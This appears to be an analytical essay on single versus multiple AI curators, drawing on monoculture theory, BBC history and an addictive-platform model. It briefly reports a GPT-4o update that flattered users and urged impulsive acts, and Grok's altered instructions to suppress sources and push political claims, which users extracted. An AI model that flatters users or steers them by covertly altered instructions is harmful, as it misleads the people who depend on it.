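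Questions without a right answer are harder to study. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put such questions to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. If every model had its own style, the 50 most similar answers to a question would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same question look somewhat alike. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness may be real, but less than the original result implied. The critique also found that changing the instructions made the answers more varied, which would be an easy remedy for a curator that writes its own summaries.

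### A bad update and an overlapping outage

In April 2025 a single update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic for users everywhere. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

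OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI later wrote of its responsibility "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

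Having many curators protected people who used another company's assistant, because they didn't get this update. This protection would have been weaker if the rivals had also trained on thumbs-up ratings, since users everywhere tend to like agreement. The incident also shows an advantage of a shared system, because one decision at one company repaired the fault for everyone. The repair came quickly because the change was sudden and easy to notice. If the model had become a little more flattering each month, the change would have been harder to notice, and comparison with an unaffected rival would have mattered more.

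Having several providers helped less on September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that such outages are common but rarely hit all three at once. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to the partners that rent computing power there. Public information did not confirm a common cause.

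If three services were each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. An overlap like the one in September could still be a coincidence, but shared data centers would make it much more likely. Google never reported an official Gemini outage, despite a spike in user complaints, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*. Gemini was therefore probably a working backup that morning, but Claude was not. An outage is obvious to everyone affected, whereas a feed can start ranking badly without users noticing.

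### Information lost when nothing breaks

A shared system can make decisions worse even when it works as designed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) demonstrates this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

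If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that in many natural models of ranking, a new evaluation's first choice is better on average than an old evaluation's second choice. By the same reasoning, they say, a hiring committee with two posts to fill should fill one, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

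They prove that there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each firm's own evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, while the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, both firms will choose the algorithm. Their two hires will be worth a total of 2.47 on average, compared with 2.48 if both firms had used their own evaluators. The loss is tiny, but it occurs even though the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator and never malfunctions.

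With many firms, the gap can be larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares monoculture, in which all firms use the same algorithm, with polyculture, in which each uses a different one. All the algorithms are equally accurate, and under polyculture their errors are independent. A candidate gets a job if any firm's score for them is above a common cutoff, so the result depends on the candidate's highest score. With 1,000 firms and errors that follow a bell curve, the most favorable error is about 3.2 standard deviations above average for nearly everyone, give or take 0.35. Since almost everyone gets about the same boost, the candidates' ranking mostly reflects their real quality. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%.

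That result holds only if extreme errors are rare. If a few errors are enormous, hiring under polyculture depends on luck instead of applicants' quality. Peng and Garg also find that monoculture benefits the applicants who are hired, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) show a limit on how much harm monoculture can do when firms are free to avoid it. They compare the total value of the people hired at a Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own source of advice, with the highest total that any choice of sources could achieve. The equilibrium total is at least half the highest total, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources.

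The proof starts with the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. At the equilibrium, some of them go to a firm that chooses earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total value, the equilibrium also achieves at least half. Otherwise, people who account for more than half of the value are still available when the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement choose. Each of those firms could get its share of that value by switching to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching at the equilibrium, the firms must already get at least as much in total.

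Losing half would still be a lot, although the bound is a worst case and typical losses may be much smaller. The bound also requires that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely to put them in the right order than in the wrong one. Sources with a systematic bias can violate this condition, and the more they do, the weaker the guarantee becomes, until there is none. A ranking that favors outrage, as engagement scores seem to, would violate it whenever an outrageous post competed with a slightly better calm one. The bound also assumes that firms can choose their own sources, so it doesn't cover a single curator that everyone has to use.

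### Combining many judgments in one system

Raghavan has since defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), co-written with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They point out that both hiring models assume errors are independent under polyculture, which isn't true of people or algorithms in reality. They add that a single system can be an ensemble, which combines the scores of several algorithms. At worst, an ensemble could simulate the whole polyculture and copy its decisions, so in principle it can always do at least as well.

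They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true quality followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's quality included a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. All firms used the same estimate under ordinary monoculture, while each firm had its own under polyculture. In the ensemble, every firm used the average of all the firms' estimates. For every number of firms tested, the ensemble's hires had the highest average quality over 1,000 runs. Polyculture came close behind, and ordinary monoculture was last.

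A polyculture has a lot of information but uses only part of it in each decision. A single estimate has an error variance of 0.25, so a candidate who scores 1 point above average has an expected quality of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points above average. An ensemble that averages ten independent estimates cuts the error variance to 0.025 and raises the expected quality to 0.98. If the ten errors have a correlation of 0.6, however, the variance falls only to 0.16 and the expected quality rises only to 0.86, so shared errors hurt an ensemble just as they hurt a polyculture.

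In practice, combining language models has been disappointing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority didn't always choose it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs failed independently, and that no combination beat the best single model.

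Chen tried sending each question to whichever model seemed most suitable. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but four selection methods achieved almost none of that gain. One of them, a language model that had read a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. These tests show that an operator can't count on getting the advantage of Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble by subscribing to 15 models and taking a majority vote. They don't quite refute Hedden and Raghavan, because that ensemble averages equally good estimates, whereas a majority vote lets weak models outvote strong ones.

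Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that ensembles are always practical. One firm may use a personality test and another may read candidates' social media, and a central system would have to collect both kinds of information to match them. For curators, the equivalent would be pooling what rival companies know about their users, which would raise privacy problems. An ensemble is also still one system, so although it can correct one component's error, a faulty update to the part that combines the scores would reach everyone.

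### Learning about things nobody has tried

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling concerns exploration, or trying options that may turn out better than they look. Suppose most people would prefer one of two songs if they heard both, but by chance the first few listeners skip it. A curator that always plays whatever has done best so far will stop playing that song and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. With several curators that keep separate records, the better song is lost only if all of them drop it. If each of five curators independently has a 20% chance of dropping it, all five will do so only 0.03% of the time.

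Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version for two options of unknown quality. Each person picks the option with the better record among the results they can see, which are either everyone's or only their own group's. Over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely than one split into groups to end up with data that favor the wrong option. The theorem concerns what society could learn by pooling all the data at the end. Until then, users of a curator that dropped the better song keep hearing the worse one, and they benefit from other curators' discoveries only if they learn of them.

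A single curator can avoid the problem by exploring deliberately. One standard method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score. A familiar song rated 0.70 with a margin of 0.05 would count as 0.75, while a new one rated 0.50 with a margin of 0.30 would count as 0.80 and get played. As people hear the new song, its margin shrinks, and it keeps getting played only if it is good. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google, Netflix and most other large platforms already experiment to some extent. Some exploration also happens unplanned, because users have different tastes and some ignore recommendations.

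An ensemble also did well in a second simulation, in which firms hired repeatedly from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from the results. Firms hired better people under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture, and they also learned more about who was good. With the ensemble, a monoculture that began with all the information from the polyculture, firms hired considerably better people than under either and learned about as much as under polyculture.

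Deliberate exploration is harder to justify for a curator that promises to serve each user. Hedden and Raghavan observe that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform later buyers. An agent faithful to its user would recommend the car that looks best now, and if all agents did so from the same data, nobody would find out about the other cars.

### From job candidates to posts

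Most of this theory is about hiring, where two firms can't employ the same person, whereas a feed can show the same article to a billion people. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox depends on the second firm having to settle for someone else, so it largely disappears for articles. If a shared curator picks articles more accurately than separate ones would, every reader gains. The paradox still applies when agents recommend something scarce. If every agent in a city sends its user to the same apartment, all but one of the users will have wasted the trip. Agents with different judgments would have spread users across more apartments.

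The limit on jobs also protects candidates, but nothing similar protects posts. Critics of monoculture fear that a person whom the shared algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They accept that this defense fails for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor, and feeds resemble film awards. When everyone uses the same curator, a writer whom it ranks too low may have no readers at all, and a larger audience for another writer does not make up for that.

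A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much different models would help such a writer. Each firm chose one of 20 language models at random to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. Interviews are more like views than jobs, because several firms can interview the same person. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if 20 firms had made unrelated choices. Some of those applicants presumably had weak résumés that any sensible reader would have rejected, so not all of the difference is error, but having 20 firms still gave applicants far fewer separate chances than the number suggests.

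Having more curators gives bad items more chances as well as good ones. If a brilliant song by an unknown singer has a 5% chance of being noticed by any one curator, it has a 40% chance of being noticed by at least one of ten independent curators. The same is true of a hoax with a 5% chance of getting past each curator's checks. How far the hoax then spreads depends on how people share things. If they forward links directly to one another, one curator's mistake can expose everybody to the hoax. If they mostly see what their own curators select, the hoax has to get past the other nine as well, and it will usually stay with the tenth of the population that saw it first.

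A single curator can still show different people different things. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that personalization or some randomness might restore part of what polyculture offers. This would help people with unusual tastes and give more items a chance to be seen, but it would not correct errors in how the curator scores items. A curator that overrates outrage will still show everyone too much of it, even if each person sees different posts.

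The exploration problem, by contrast, applies almost fully to feeds. A firm whose favorite candidate has taken another job must try somebody else, but a feed can keep showing its most popular video to everyone. Exploration therefore depends on the operator choosing to test new items, and a larger operator can test more of them. Suppose a curator with a billion users shows each of them 100 items a day, one of them untested. If each new item needs 1,000 views for a fair trial, the curator can test a million items a day, while a rival with a million users that does the same can test 1,000. This works for songs, where a failed trial wastes three minutes of the listener's time. Testing an unfamiliar kind of post about dieting on teenagers could do much more harm, and the harm might take months to show. By then, a curator that served everyone could have shown such posts to a whole generation.

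## Who controls a single curator and how its values get corrected

An operator can repair a fault once it accepts that something has gone wrong. A mistaken value is harder to correct, because the curator may be doing exactly what its operator wants. Someone who expects a single curator to entrench such mistakes could argue as follows:

1. Some of the curator's values will be wrong or will become outdated.
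2. The curator shapes the opinions by which people would judge it.
3. People have no other source of ideas strong enough to offset this influence.
4. Its mistakes may therefore persist, because the people who could demand a correction don't see the need for one.

Some of a curator's values will almost certainly be wrong. Koralus gives the example of employees in Europe and the United States, who for much of the twentieth century could commonly expect a pension based on their final salary. They could sensibly accept what they were given without much thought, but after pension reforms the same habit left people unprepared. A curator that learned in 1980 to spare its users articles about retirement planning would have served them badly by 2000. But rival curators would make such mistakes too, so the case against a single curator depends on whether it could keep people from noticing its mistakes.

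Koralus suggests that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an AI that helps with most decisions could change its users' standards, including the standards they use to decide whether to keep using it. Someone who has read only short, cheerful news summaries for ten years may judge a rival AI by how short and cheerful its summaries are. The experiments with re-ranked feeds found only a small influence on political opinion, but they lasted six months at most, and the participants still had their other sources of information.

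Nobody can run an experiment that gives a whole country one curator for decades. The history of British broadcasting offers a rough substitute.

### The BBC's monopoly

From the early 1920s until 1955, the BBC was Britain's only broadcaster. *British Broadcasting in Transition* (Paulu, 1961) traces the monopoly to administrative convenience, since the Post Office, which licensed broadcasting, did not want to choose among 24 applicants. John Reith, who ran the BBC until 1938, gave the monopoly a moral purpose. *British Broadcasting* (Coase, 1950) quotes him telling a government committee in 1925 that radio should bring into people's homes "all that is best in every department of human knowledge, endeavour and achievement". When critics complained that he didn't give listeners what they wanted, Reith replied that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". He thought a monopoly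 was "essential ethically", because otherwise no single set of standards could apply across the country.

Reith's standards were strictest on Sundays, which he thought people should not spend on sport, motoring or "parading about the streets". In the 1920s the BBC broadcast nothing during church hours except complete services. It played two hours of music in the afternoon, then usually went off the air until 8 or 8:30 p.m., when it broadcast a short service.

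In the 1930s many listeners turned to Radio Normandy and Radio Luxembourg, foreign stations that carried English-language programs paid for by British advertisers. Firms spent about £200,000 on such advertising in 1934 and £1.7 million in 1938. Surveys in 1938 found that Sunday listening to foreign commercial programs was of the same order of magnitude as listening to the BBC. On weekdays, about half of the foreign listening took place when the BBC was off the air, and only a small proportion of listeners chose the foreign programs when it was on. People seem to have left mainly when the BBC offered nothing they wanted. Coase concludes that the BBC's monopoly did much to create this foreign competition, because if Britain had had several broadcasters, at least one would probably have offered popular programs on Sundays.

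The BBC and the government tried to stop the broadcasts. In 1933 BBC representatives persuaded an international union of broadcasters to condemn programs aimed at another country's listeners against the wishes of that country's broadcaster. The Post Office refused to provide telephone lines to carry programs to the foreign stations, so producers recorded them on gramophone records and took these to the Continent. At a conference in Cairo in 1938, Britain proposed banning foreign-language advertising programs from the main European wavelengths. The vote tied at 15 to 15, with 23 abstentions.

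Charles Siepmann, the BBC's Director of Talks, said in 1933 that a popular vote on programs would probably eliminate much of the BBC's most significant work. He may have been right, and the foreign stations' popularity doesn't show that they did their listeners any good. But an operator that sets out to improve its audience's taste can dismiss almost any complaint as a sign that the audience's taste still needs improving.

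### Whether listeners could still judge it

The BBC did not persuade the public that it should be the only broadcaster. In a 1946 poll that Coase reprints, 47% wanted to keep the monopoly and 40% wanted commercial broadcasting as well. The highest social class favored the monopoly by 63% to 31%, but the lowest opposed it by 44% to 40%. In 1951, a month after another government committee recommended keeping the monopoly, Time reported a Gallup poll in which 52% thought it a bad thing and 65% thought the BBC might improve if it had a competitor. The polls show that much of the public could still imagine something better after a generation with one broadcaster, but they don't prove that opinion had shifted, because the questions differed.

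People who wrote and made speeches about broadcasting were more united, and Coase found that virtually none of them criticized the monopoly in 1936. He attributes much of this to Reith and the BBC's own publicity, but also points to self-interest. Newspapers feared losing advertising to commercial radio, and educated people liked the BBC's programs. So the curator's strongest supporters were the people it already suited, who also had the most say over its future.

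The BBC's example is only weak evidence about AI. The BBC broadcast the same few programs to everyone, and its listeners also had newspapers, books and foreign stations. An assistant that chose all of a person's reading and answered their questions about politics would leave them with far fewer independent sources.

Coase rebutted the arguments for the BBC's monopoly. Broadcasters had to share a limited number of wavelengths, so a central authority had to allocate them, but the American system showed that this authority did not also have to run the stations or make the programs. Supporters also warned that the alternative was American-style commercial radio. Coase replied that they were confusing how many broadcasters there should be with who should pay for them. The government could have divided radio owners' license fees among several independent broadcasters. In terms of the two-by-two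 comparison at the start, the BBC's supporters were comparing one public curator with many commercial ones, while Coase wanted people to consider many curators with a public purpose.

That left the argument that only a monopoly could carry out a unified program policy. Coase accepted its logic but thought that its assumptions required a totalitarian philosophy, or something close to one. He also doubted that the BBC could be impartial, since its staff had to decide which issues and opinions deserved airtime. He argued that any broadcaster has biases, but that those of a single broadcaster are more dangerous because they may be hard to discover. Before the Second World War, the BBC kept Winston Churchill off the air when he wanted to criticize the policy of appeasing Germany. People connected with the BBC later admitted that this was a mistake, and Coase thought the mistake would have been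 less likely if Churchill could have gone to another broadcaster. Even so, he concluded only that the case for keeping the monopoly was not overwhelming, not that the monopoly should end.

### What changed when a rival arrived

The law already provided for correction, because the BBC's charter ran for a fixed term and a committee usually reviewed its work before renewal. The committees that reported in 1926, 1936 and 1951 all endorsed the monopoly. The television monopoly ended largely because of an election. The Labour government left office in October 1951 before renewing the charter, and the Conservatives who replaced it wanted competition in television. Parliament authorised commercial television in 1954 and broadcasts began in September 1955, though the BBC kept its monopoly of domestic radio. Voters and Parliament could overrule the curator, but it took about three decades. It might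 have been harder if the curator had also chosen what voters read about the election.

The new service, Independent Television (ITV), was popular at once. Among viewers who could receive both services, the BBC's own research found that ITV had 67% of the audience in the third quarter of 1958 and 63% two years later. Paulu judged that television had improved overall, although the BBC had warned that competition would drive out good programs. BBC television news became much better, and both broadcasters covered public controversies more boldly. In 1958 Granada, one of the ITV companies, broke with tradition by covering a by-election in Rochdale. During the 1959 general election, the BBC and ITV made their own election programs and reported the campaign in their daily news. Broadcasters had not previously been free to do either. The BBC's annual reports showed no general fall in its share of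 serious programs.

Competition also had drawbacks. The BBC's spending per hour of television rose from £2,188 in 1954–55 to £4,005 in 1959–60, which Paulu attributes mainly to competition. ITV showed almost no serious music and put most of its regular serious programs outside the peak evening hours.

Some of the improvement might have come just from having a second channel, which the BBC had wanted to run itself. Paulu believed that competition produced a wider range of programs than the BBC would have offered on two channels, but that comparison can't be tested. ITV was also closely regulated. A public authority owned its transmitters and supervised its programs, and advertisers could buy time between programs but could not supply the programs. The British experience is therefore evidence for a regulated rival over a monopoly, but much weaker evidence about open competition for attention.

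### Deliberate capture

Reith wanted to do good, and the BBC's errors were mostly sincere. An owner, a government or an intruder could also change a curator's values on purpose.

This has already happened with Grok, the AI assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without asking. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered the instructions without authorization to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company didn't say who, but promised to publish the instructions and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

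People noticed the claims about South Africa quickly because they were so out of place. The earlier change was harder to notice, since an answer doesn't show which sources were left out. It came to light because users got Grok to reveal its instructions. Neither change affected people who used other assistants.

A government may be able to control a curator without giving it orders. British ministers could veto BBC programs and could appoint and dismiss its governors. According to Paulu, no government ever vetoed an individual program. But in 1932, after the Cabinet objected to a planned talk by a former German submarine commander, the BBC canceled the talk to avoid a threatened veto. A curator that has never been overruled may therefore just be avoiding what its government would block.

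Outsiders can also exploit a curator without breaking into it, by tailoring their material to its criteria. Koralus argues that centrally set criteria give people a reason to do this, and notes that agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Such help becomes more valuable as a single set of criteria serves more people.

The value of capturing a curator can grow faster than the share of the population it serves. Suppose, with invented figures, that whoever controls a curator can get 2% of its users to switch their votes from one candidate to the other. If the curator serves everyone, the gap between the candidates changes by 4 percentage points, enough to reverse a 2-point win. If it serves a tenth of the voters, the gap changes by only 0.4 points, which is not enough. With ten equal curators, an attacker would have to capture six to reverse the result. A single operator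 could spend ten times as much on security as each of ten smaller ones, but attackers would also have much more to gain, and security would not stop the owner from manipulating users.

This advantage of having many curators depends on their being hard to capture together. If they all run on one company's model, changing that model may be enough to capture them all. A government can also bind them all with one rule. Britain's Fourteen-Day Rule, for example, barred broadcasters from discussing any subject that Parliament was debating or would debate within two weeks. The BBC had followed it voluntarily for about a decade before the government formally imposed it in July 1955, and it also applied to ITV, which opened that September. The government suspended the rule in December 1956. Paulu thinks competition at least hastened such improvements, so ITV may have helped to remove the rule after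 first being bound by it.

Owners with a common interest can also act together without government pressure. In January 1933, members of the Newspaper Proprietors' Association, whose papers competed for readers, agreed not to use foreign radio stations for publicity and to keep announcements of sponsored broadcasts out of the advertisements they printed. The *Sunday Referee*, which sponsored programs from Normandy and Paris, refused to stop and left the association. It rejoined in November 1934, after giving up the broadcasts. The boycott shows that competitors can jointly limit what the public hears about, though one of them was able to defy the rest for nearly two years.

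### Audits and legal control

A single curator may be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that having one hiring algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because its ranking directly determines who gets a job. Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates. Firm A ranks them Ann, Ben, Carl, and Firm B ranks them Ann, Carl, Ben. If Firm A hires first, it takes Ann, Firm B takes Carl, and Ben has no job. If Firm B hires first, Carl has no job. To learn why Ben was rejected, an investigator has to examine both rankings and the order in which the firms hired. If both firms used the same ranking, the person at the bottom would have no job whichever firm hired first.

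The advantage is smaller for feeds, because one curator showing an article doesn't stop another from showing it. A regulator could test ten curators separately, though that would mean ten audits and ten companies to correct. Personalization is a bigger obstacle because, as Koralus points out, when an AI steers everyone differently, people have no shared experience to base a public complaint on. British listeners could all hear the long gaps in the BBC's Sunday schedule, whereas a user whose feed leaves out a politician can't tell whether other people's feeds do the same. An auditor could find out by comparing many users' feeds, but only with access to the operator's records.

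Audits also work best when people agree on what counts as an error. An auditor can check whether a curator shows women fewer job advertisements than equally qualified men. It is much harder to check whether a curator gives too much weight to calm and too little to political awareness, because the auditor may share the curator's assumptions. The BBC's reviewers had plenty of evidence and still recommended the monopoly each time. Coase complained that in 1925 the Post Office presented the committee with only the case for a single broadcaster, when it should have set out the alternatives.

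Legal control has a similar limitation, because a government that can correct a curator's values can also impose its own. Parliament could require a single wellbeing curator to publish its criteria, hear appeals and apply for renewal every ten years. It would have only one body to supervise and hold responsible for what people saw. But the law can also bind several curators, as it did when Parliament placed ITV under a public authority, so accountability doesn't require a monopoly.

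The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2023) that theories of free speech give too little guidance on how to distribute attention. They mostly concern the limits of expression, and assume that healthy public debate will follow if those limits are right. Companies that run online platforms also decide whose speech gets heard, and Lazar thinks this power needs its own principles. Churchill was free to attack appeasement in Parliament, but the BBC controlled access to the largest audience in the country. In other work, Lazar holds that whoever has such power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and their right to hold it. A curator that made everyone happier would still have to meet the last two requirements.

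### When nobody can correct the curator

The long-term version of the argument concerns a curator that nobody can replace. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom does not assume that a singleton would be bad. It could prevent arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, much as a single curator would have no rival to outdo with late-night alerts. But nobody outside a singleton could correct it if it went wrong.

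A single curator would not necessarily be a singleton. The BBC was far from one, since Parliament could license a competitor and Luxembourg could ignore British protests. A curator would come closer if it served every country and influenced voters and officials enough that they never licensed an alternative. That would take much more influence than the feed experiments found, though they tested small changes to a few sites, not control over most of what people see.

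If a curator's mistake has a chance r of being corrected each year, it lasts 1/r years on average. With a 5% chance, the average is 20 years. If the curator's influence on opinion cuts the chance to 0.5%, the average rises to 200 years, and as r approaches zero the mistake becomes permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and thinks society should keep its options open because no generation is likely to have all its values right. A curator's good values would last longer too, so how bad lock-in is depends on which values are locked in. But people who are unsure which of their values are mistaken have reason to keep the chance of correction well above zero.

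In human institutions, r stays above zero partly because the people in charge leave. Frederick Ogilvie, who succeeded Reith at the BBC in 1938, was publicly criticizing its monopoly by 1946. Coase thought the monopoly might never have gained such formidable support if, among other accidents of history, Reith had shared Ogilvie's views. An AI curator doesn't retire, and its operator can copy its goals unchanged into each new version. New managers could still choose different goals, but the curator might have selected the picture of the world they grew up with.

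## How competition for attention can make services worse

British television improved after the BBC got a competitor, but Parliament had placed that competitor under close supervision. When companies compete for people's time without such supervision, they may treat users worse than a single company would, because each company gains by taking time from the others whether or not users benefit.

### A model of addictive services

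The economists Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, study companies that give their services away and earn more the longer people use them. Their model has one user and any number of companies, and it runs in three steps:

1. All the companies choose at once how addictive to make their services, and the user sees what they chose.
2. The user decides which services to join, if any.
3. The user divides their time among the services they joined.

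Addictiveness, written d, here means any design choice that makes a service less worth joining but makes extra time on it more tempting. An example might be a game that takes away a player's rewards after a day's absence. Most people would rather have the game without that rule, but they play more because of it.

A user who spends an amount of time a on a service gets a value of u(a, d) from it. This value rises with a, though more and more slowly, and falls with d. But the value of a little *more* time rises with d. Time also has a cost, C, because the user could be working, sleeping or seeing friends, and there is a cap, A, on the total time the user can give to all the services. The user therefore maximizes:

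u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … - C(a₁ + a₂ + …), with a₁ + a₂ + … no greater than A

A user who joins nothing gets zero. Each company's payoff is the amount of time it gets.

Ichihashi and Kim suggest two ways such a trade-off could arise. The first is habit. People deciding whether to install an app may foresee needing more and more of it to get the same satisfaction. The second is the use of personal data, which doesn't involve addiction in the ordinary sense. A service asks for data at sign-up, which people dislike giving, and then uses it to make every hour of use more rewarding. Personal agents resemble the second case, since giving an agent access to one's email is intrusive but makes the agent more useful from then on.

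Competition affects a company's choice of d in two opposite ways. A user who has other services loses less by refusing to join this one, so the company has to lower d to make joining worthwhile. But a company with rivals can also gain from raising d, even when the user's total time stays the same, because the user shifts time toward the more tempting service. Economists call this business stealing. Neither effect applies to a monopolist, because its users have no other service to go to and it has no rivals to take time from.

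### A worked example

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with these functions:

u(a, d) = 1 - e^(-(a - d))

C(a) = 0.5a

On a service with d = 0, a user gains from spending more time until a reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. A user with time to spare stops there.

Suppose first that A = 0.6. One non-addictive service already gets all of the user's time, so a monopolist can't get more time by raising d. It sets d = 0, and the user's surplus (the value of the service minus the cost of the time) is 1 - e^(-0.6) - 0.3 = 0.151.

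With two companies, the user divides the 0.6 so that a little more time would be equally tempting on either service. The first company then gets:

a₁ = 0.3 + (d₁ - d₂)/2

If neither service is addictive, each company gets 0.3. If the first raises its d to 0.05, it gets 0.325 and leaves its rival with 0.275. Both companies have this incentive, and it stops only when the user would do just as well by dropping one of them:

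2(1 - e^(-(0.3 - d))) - 0.3 = 1 - e^(-(0.6 - d)) - 0.3

The left side is the surplus from using both services, and the right side is the surplus from using one. The solution is d = 0.070, which gives the user a surplus of 0.112. Two non-addictive services would have given 0.218, so the race roughly halves the user's surplus. The companies gain nothing from it, because each still gets 0.3.

Now suppose A = 1. A user of one non-addictive service would stop at 0.69, so a monopolist can get more time by raising d. The user's preferred time is ln 2 + d, which reaches 1 when d = 0.307. At that point the surplus is zero, as it was for the most engaging content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreishness. Two rivals can't raise d that far, because the user would leave one for the other. They stop at d = 0.163, and the user keeps a surplus of 0.072.

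In this example, users do better with the monopolist when A is below 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.81, and with two rivals when A is just above that. By A = 2, users get nothing in either case.

Ichihashi and Kim interpret A either as a literal number of hours or as a measure of how far addictive features can increase people's total use. If A is low, people already give these services about as much time as they can, and a new feature mostly moves time from one app to another. If A is high, features can still draw time away from sleep, work and friends. A monopolist would exploit this fully, so users need a rival service to turn to.

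At A = 0.6, the monopolist would get the same 0.6 at any d up to about 0.24, so its restraint depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that it picks the d users like best. If it picked the highest d in that range, users would get nothing, and competition would help them even when time is scarce. The assumption becomes unnecessary if addictive features cost money to develop, since a monopolist then saves money by leaving them out.

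This monopolist wants attention as much as the rivals do and has no wellbeing objective. It treats users well at A = 0.6 only because treating them badly would gain it nothing. The example therefore compares one engagement curator with two, and it doesn't support the idea that a single company will look after its users. A curator with a wellbeing objective would set d = 0 even at A = 1, where the monopolist takes the whole benefit for itself.

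### The number of services and the number of owners

Replacing a monopolist with two rivals increases both the number of owners and the number of services. To separate these changes, Ichihashi and Kim also consider one owner that runs both services and offers them as a package. The table applies the same formulas to all three cases.

| Time cap A | Market | Addictiveness d | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
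| 0.6 | One service | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | Two services, rival owners | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | Two services, one owner | 0 | 0.218 |
| 1 | One service | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1 | Two services, rival owners | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| 1 | Two services, one owner | 0 | 0.287 |

Users do best with the joint owner in both cases. At A = 1, two non-addictive services fill the user's time, so the owner has no reason to raise d. Users do better with rivals than with the single service at A = 1, but much worse than with the same two services under one owner. A joint owner would also raise d if users had enough time to spare, and Ichihashi and Kim prove that users do at least as well with rivals once A is large enough. But adding more rivals has much the same effect as giving users less time, so it makes a harmful race more likely.

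A single curator for everything would resemble the joint owner more than the single service, because it could offer all the variety that rivals offer. If it aimed for engagement, it would show restraint only as long as that variety was enough to fill people's time.

The race also depends on people using several services at once. If each user could join only one, both companies would set d = 0. If both started at 0.07, a company that cut its d to 0.06 would get all of the user's time instead of half, so each would undercut the other until both reached 0. Neither company could steal business after the user had joined, because the user would spend no time on the other service. The user's surplus would be 0.151 at A = 0.6 and 0.153 at A = 1, higher than when two rivals share the user.

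That encouraging result may not apply to personal agents, even if many people rely on only one. The model assumes that users know how addictive each service is before they choose, and that companies can't change it afterward. But an agent that has learned someone's habits over two years is hard to leave, and the company that owns it could make it more addictive once the user depends on it. A person with one agent may also use several feeds, games and video apps, which compete with the agent for time.

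### Ways to stop the race

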